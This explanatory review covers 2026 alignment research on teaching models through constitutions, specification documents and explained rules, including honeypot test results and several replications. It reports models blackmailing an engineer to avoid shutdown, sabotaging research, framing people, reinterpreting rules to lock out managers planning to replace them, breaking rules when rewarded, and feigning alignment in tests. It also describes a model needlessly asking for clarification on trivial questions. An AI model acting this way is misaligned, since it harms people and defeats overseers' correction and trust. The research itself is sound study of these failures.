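Learning to reason about a policy does not erase what a model learned before. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on policy reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The smaller models picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. When given each harmful request eight times, they answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer. Their internal states were also closer to those of the original models after unsafe answers than after safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests by choosing, from each set of eight answers, the one least like the original model's.

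### What reasons add to examples

Anthropic measured the value of teaching models reasons after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests with fictional scenarios. They and other companies' models sometimes took drastic steps, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own, using tools such as email.

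They tried to fill the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to do wrong. The opportunities were to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
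| Correct behaviour in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Correct behaviour with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples behind the 15% result were very similar to the test, and the assistant resisted temptation in all of them. To add reasons, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write new responses with extra instructions in its prompt, such as being "deeply opposed to deception", and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses discussed, for example, why altering performance data would be falsification, while the earlier ones often just ignored the temptation. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the model's separate hidden reasoning was switched off.

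The advice examples were much less like the test, because in them a user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. For example, a manager who could finish a worthwhile project on time by evading an audit might ask what to do. Yet three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with reasons.

### How Anthropic produced the advice

Claude wrote the advice examples in six steps:

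1. Divide the constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it.
5. Write a response, with instructions in the prompt to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to match it as closely as possible.

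Kutasov and colleagues then left out steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the rate of misconduct was 2%, too close to 1% to count as a real difference. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than the 22% of the model with no further training. The unrevised responses came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so general instructions were not enough. No version included a rewrite without the section of the constitution, so the experiment does not show whether that section made the difference or whether any careful second draft would have.

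The token counts cover only the finished text. They leave out the several rounds of drafting and review for each response, the many versions of the datasets that the researchers tried, and the work people did to write the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many hours or how much money all this took. Even so, the smaller dataset would save a lot of time if people had to write the text. At 30 words a minute and three words for every four tokens, typing three million tokens would take about 1,250 hours, and typing 85 million would take about 35,000.

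### How training on the test can hide a problem

Kutasov and colleagues treat blackmail in honeypot tests as a symptom of a broader fault. Training on scenarios that resemble those tests stops the blackmail, but if the fault remains, developers can no longer use the tests to detect it.

This seems to have happened to some extent. Training on honeypot-like scenarios lowered misconduct in the honeypots, but not on a separate automated audit that covers many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice had the best overall misconduct score on the audit.

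Good results from training on advice are therefore more informative, since the model had to generalise from advising a person to acting on its own. However, the researchers checked honeypot scores while developing the advice dataset, so they may have partly selected data that suited those tests.

### Teaching the document before the examples

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A language model wrote this material as ordinary articles and fiction instead of conversations. Training on a large collection of it reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which also rewarded harmless behaviour.

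In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied the documents' effect more closely. They trained models on varied artificial documents that discuss a specification, then fine-tuned the models on examples of the behaviour it describes. The first step, midtraining, comes between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning on conversations.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that list the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains the preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

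The conversations were underspecified because they fit both explanations, and the documents determined how each copy generalised. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

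Li and colleagues then wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, but for the test the researchers put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that the company might replace it. The table shows how often two models took harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
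|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining on the documents also reduced the number of examples needed to match fine-tuning alone. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer, and Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning or 10 times fewer with it.

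These savings don't count the documents, which total 41 million tokens. Suppose the documents reduce the number of examples a developer needs from 80,000 to 2,000. That is about 526 tokens of documents for each of the 78,000 examples avoided. If those examples would have averaged fewer tokens than that, the total amount of training text goes up. Midtraining still makes sense if examples are harder to produce than documents, or if the same documents support several rounds of fine-tuning.

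The advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. With the most data, fine-tuning on written reasoning alone reduced Qwen3-32B's misconduct to almost zero, which left little for midtraining to improve. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods. Li and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once.

### Bare rules, more rules and explained rules

Developers disagree about how much a specification should explain. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec as leaning towards clear rules and Claude's constitution towards values and judgement. Explanations might help a model work out what to do when no rule applies, while more detailed rules might leave less room for misreading.

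To compare these approaches, they wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added enough subrules to match the second in length. They trained each model on the same amount of text. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might treat a rule about protecting company data as a reason to lock out the managers who plan to replace the model.

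| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

A later experiment did not find this advantage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model the same rules in three forms: with no reason, with the reason that its constitution assigns them, and with a reason based on a value. The form made little difference. When later training rewarded the model for breaking the rules, it learned to break them in all three cases, often reasoning that the rules did not apply.

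This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The value was loyalty to the United States, so the constitution justified avoiding harm by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model might generalise better from a reason more closely connected to harm. The study also used only one model and taught it each constitution only once. Its other finding is consistent with the view of Kutasov and colleagues, who do not expect their own methods to protect a model whose later training rewards cheating.

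### Attempts to reproduce the results

The most direct replication at another company was only partly successful. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind used similar methods to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. Training on example conversations improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, which differed from the training data, for example by involving tools or sustained pressure from a user. Training on documents improved most of the results but not all.

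For many weeks the team got no benefit from documents, and early versions often damaged the model's other abilities. Models could also list the traits before they reliably acted on them. The document that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team did not test whether those explanations caused the improvement.

A model can also learn more from examples than their writers intend. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote conversations in which it did. The model then asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each conversation was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few cases where the right response was to answer. The team now uses a language model to search each dataset for such patterns before training.

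OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a negative result a few months earlier. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither kind. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and similar problems.

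The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations. Their average scores were indistinguishable on realistic tests in which the model acted as an agent, and on one conversation test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. But these documents described fictional cases and did not teach the model its own specification. OpenAI also left out safety training, so this experiment could not show whether documents make later examples of good conduct more effective, as they did for Li and colleagues.

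### Two per cent of the examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter. Under the charter, which never mentions price, they send qualified crews in a fixed order of priority, starting with those that have had the fewest voyages that year. Another set described dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew.

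The models trained first on 190 million tokens of either the charter documents or the profit documents, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the fairest crew under the charter was also the cheapest. Baines and colleagues then tested them on assignments where the two differed. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This reproduces the cheese result in models of up to 110 billion parameters.

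A small share of contrary examples weakened the effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The model with the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse test, the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

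Only 164 examples could have such a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives. The 164 were the only ones that showed what to do when the motives conflict, and they all showed the same choice. A developer therefore cannot count on documents to correct a small, consistent mistake in the examples.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models can learn rules from documents when no fine-tuning example demonstrates them. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the documents. The largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so the models had learned partly from those examples.

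The charter is an arbitrary procedure in an invented world. Explained moral principles, which connect to much else that a model has read, may hold up better. Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment once, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have more effective unpublished methods.

### Whether the model uses the principles

Training on principles is still training on data, so a sentence in a constitution changes the network in the same way as a sentence in a novel. Nothing in the architecture makes an answer depend on a stated principle, whereas Steerling's named concepts feed directly into its token scores. A principle taught this way also constrains the network less directly than a penalty would, although a later stage of training can add a penalty.

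The method therefore gives no guarantee. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their honeypots does not rule out harmful action elsewhere. For a rule that a program can check, such as a ban on deleting a company's backups, developers can get a guarantee by blocking the command outside the model, but a program cannot check compliance with most of a constitution.

The cheese and dispatch experiments are the best evidence that the content of a principle affects behaviour. The researchers changed only the documents, and the models' choices in new situations changed to match. This goes further than the orbit network, which never learned to apply Newton's law to a new task. But a model could pass these tests by learning a general preference for cheap or American things, without using any principle when it chooses.

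A model's account of its principles is poor evidence that it follows them. In the dispatch experiment, the model trained with 2% conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that obeyed it. In a related test with written reasoning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. But they also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that a model can learn the constitution as a description of someone else.

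Models can often tell when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from their behaviour in tests. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), when developers suspect a model of pretending to be aligned, good conduct in a honeypot is not evidence that it is aligned, although misconduct is evidence that it isn't. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it, but they might still have recognised the scenarios as artificial. OpenAI raises the related possibility that training on documents about AI safety makes a model better at spotting tests instead of better behaved.

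Researchers could help settle this by looking for the internal features that represent a principle, suppressing them, and checking whether the model's decisions change in the situations the principle covers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider similarly removed parts of an agent to find out whether it relied on its simulation. The experiments on constitutions and specifications described here measured only what the models wrote and did.
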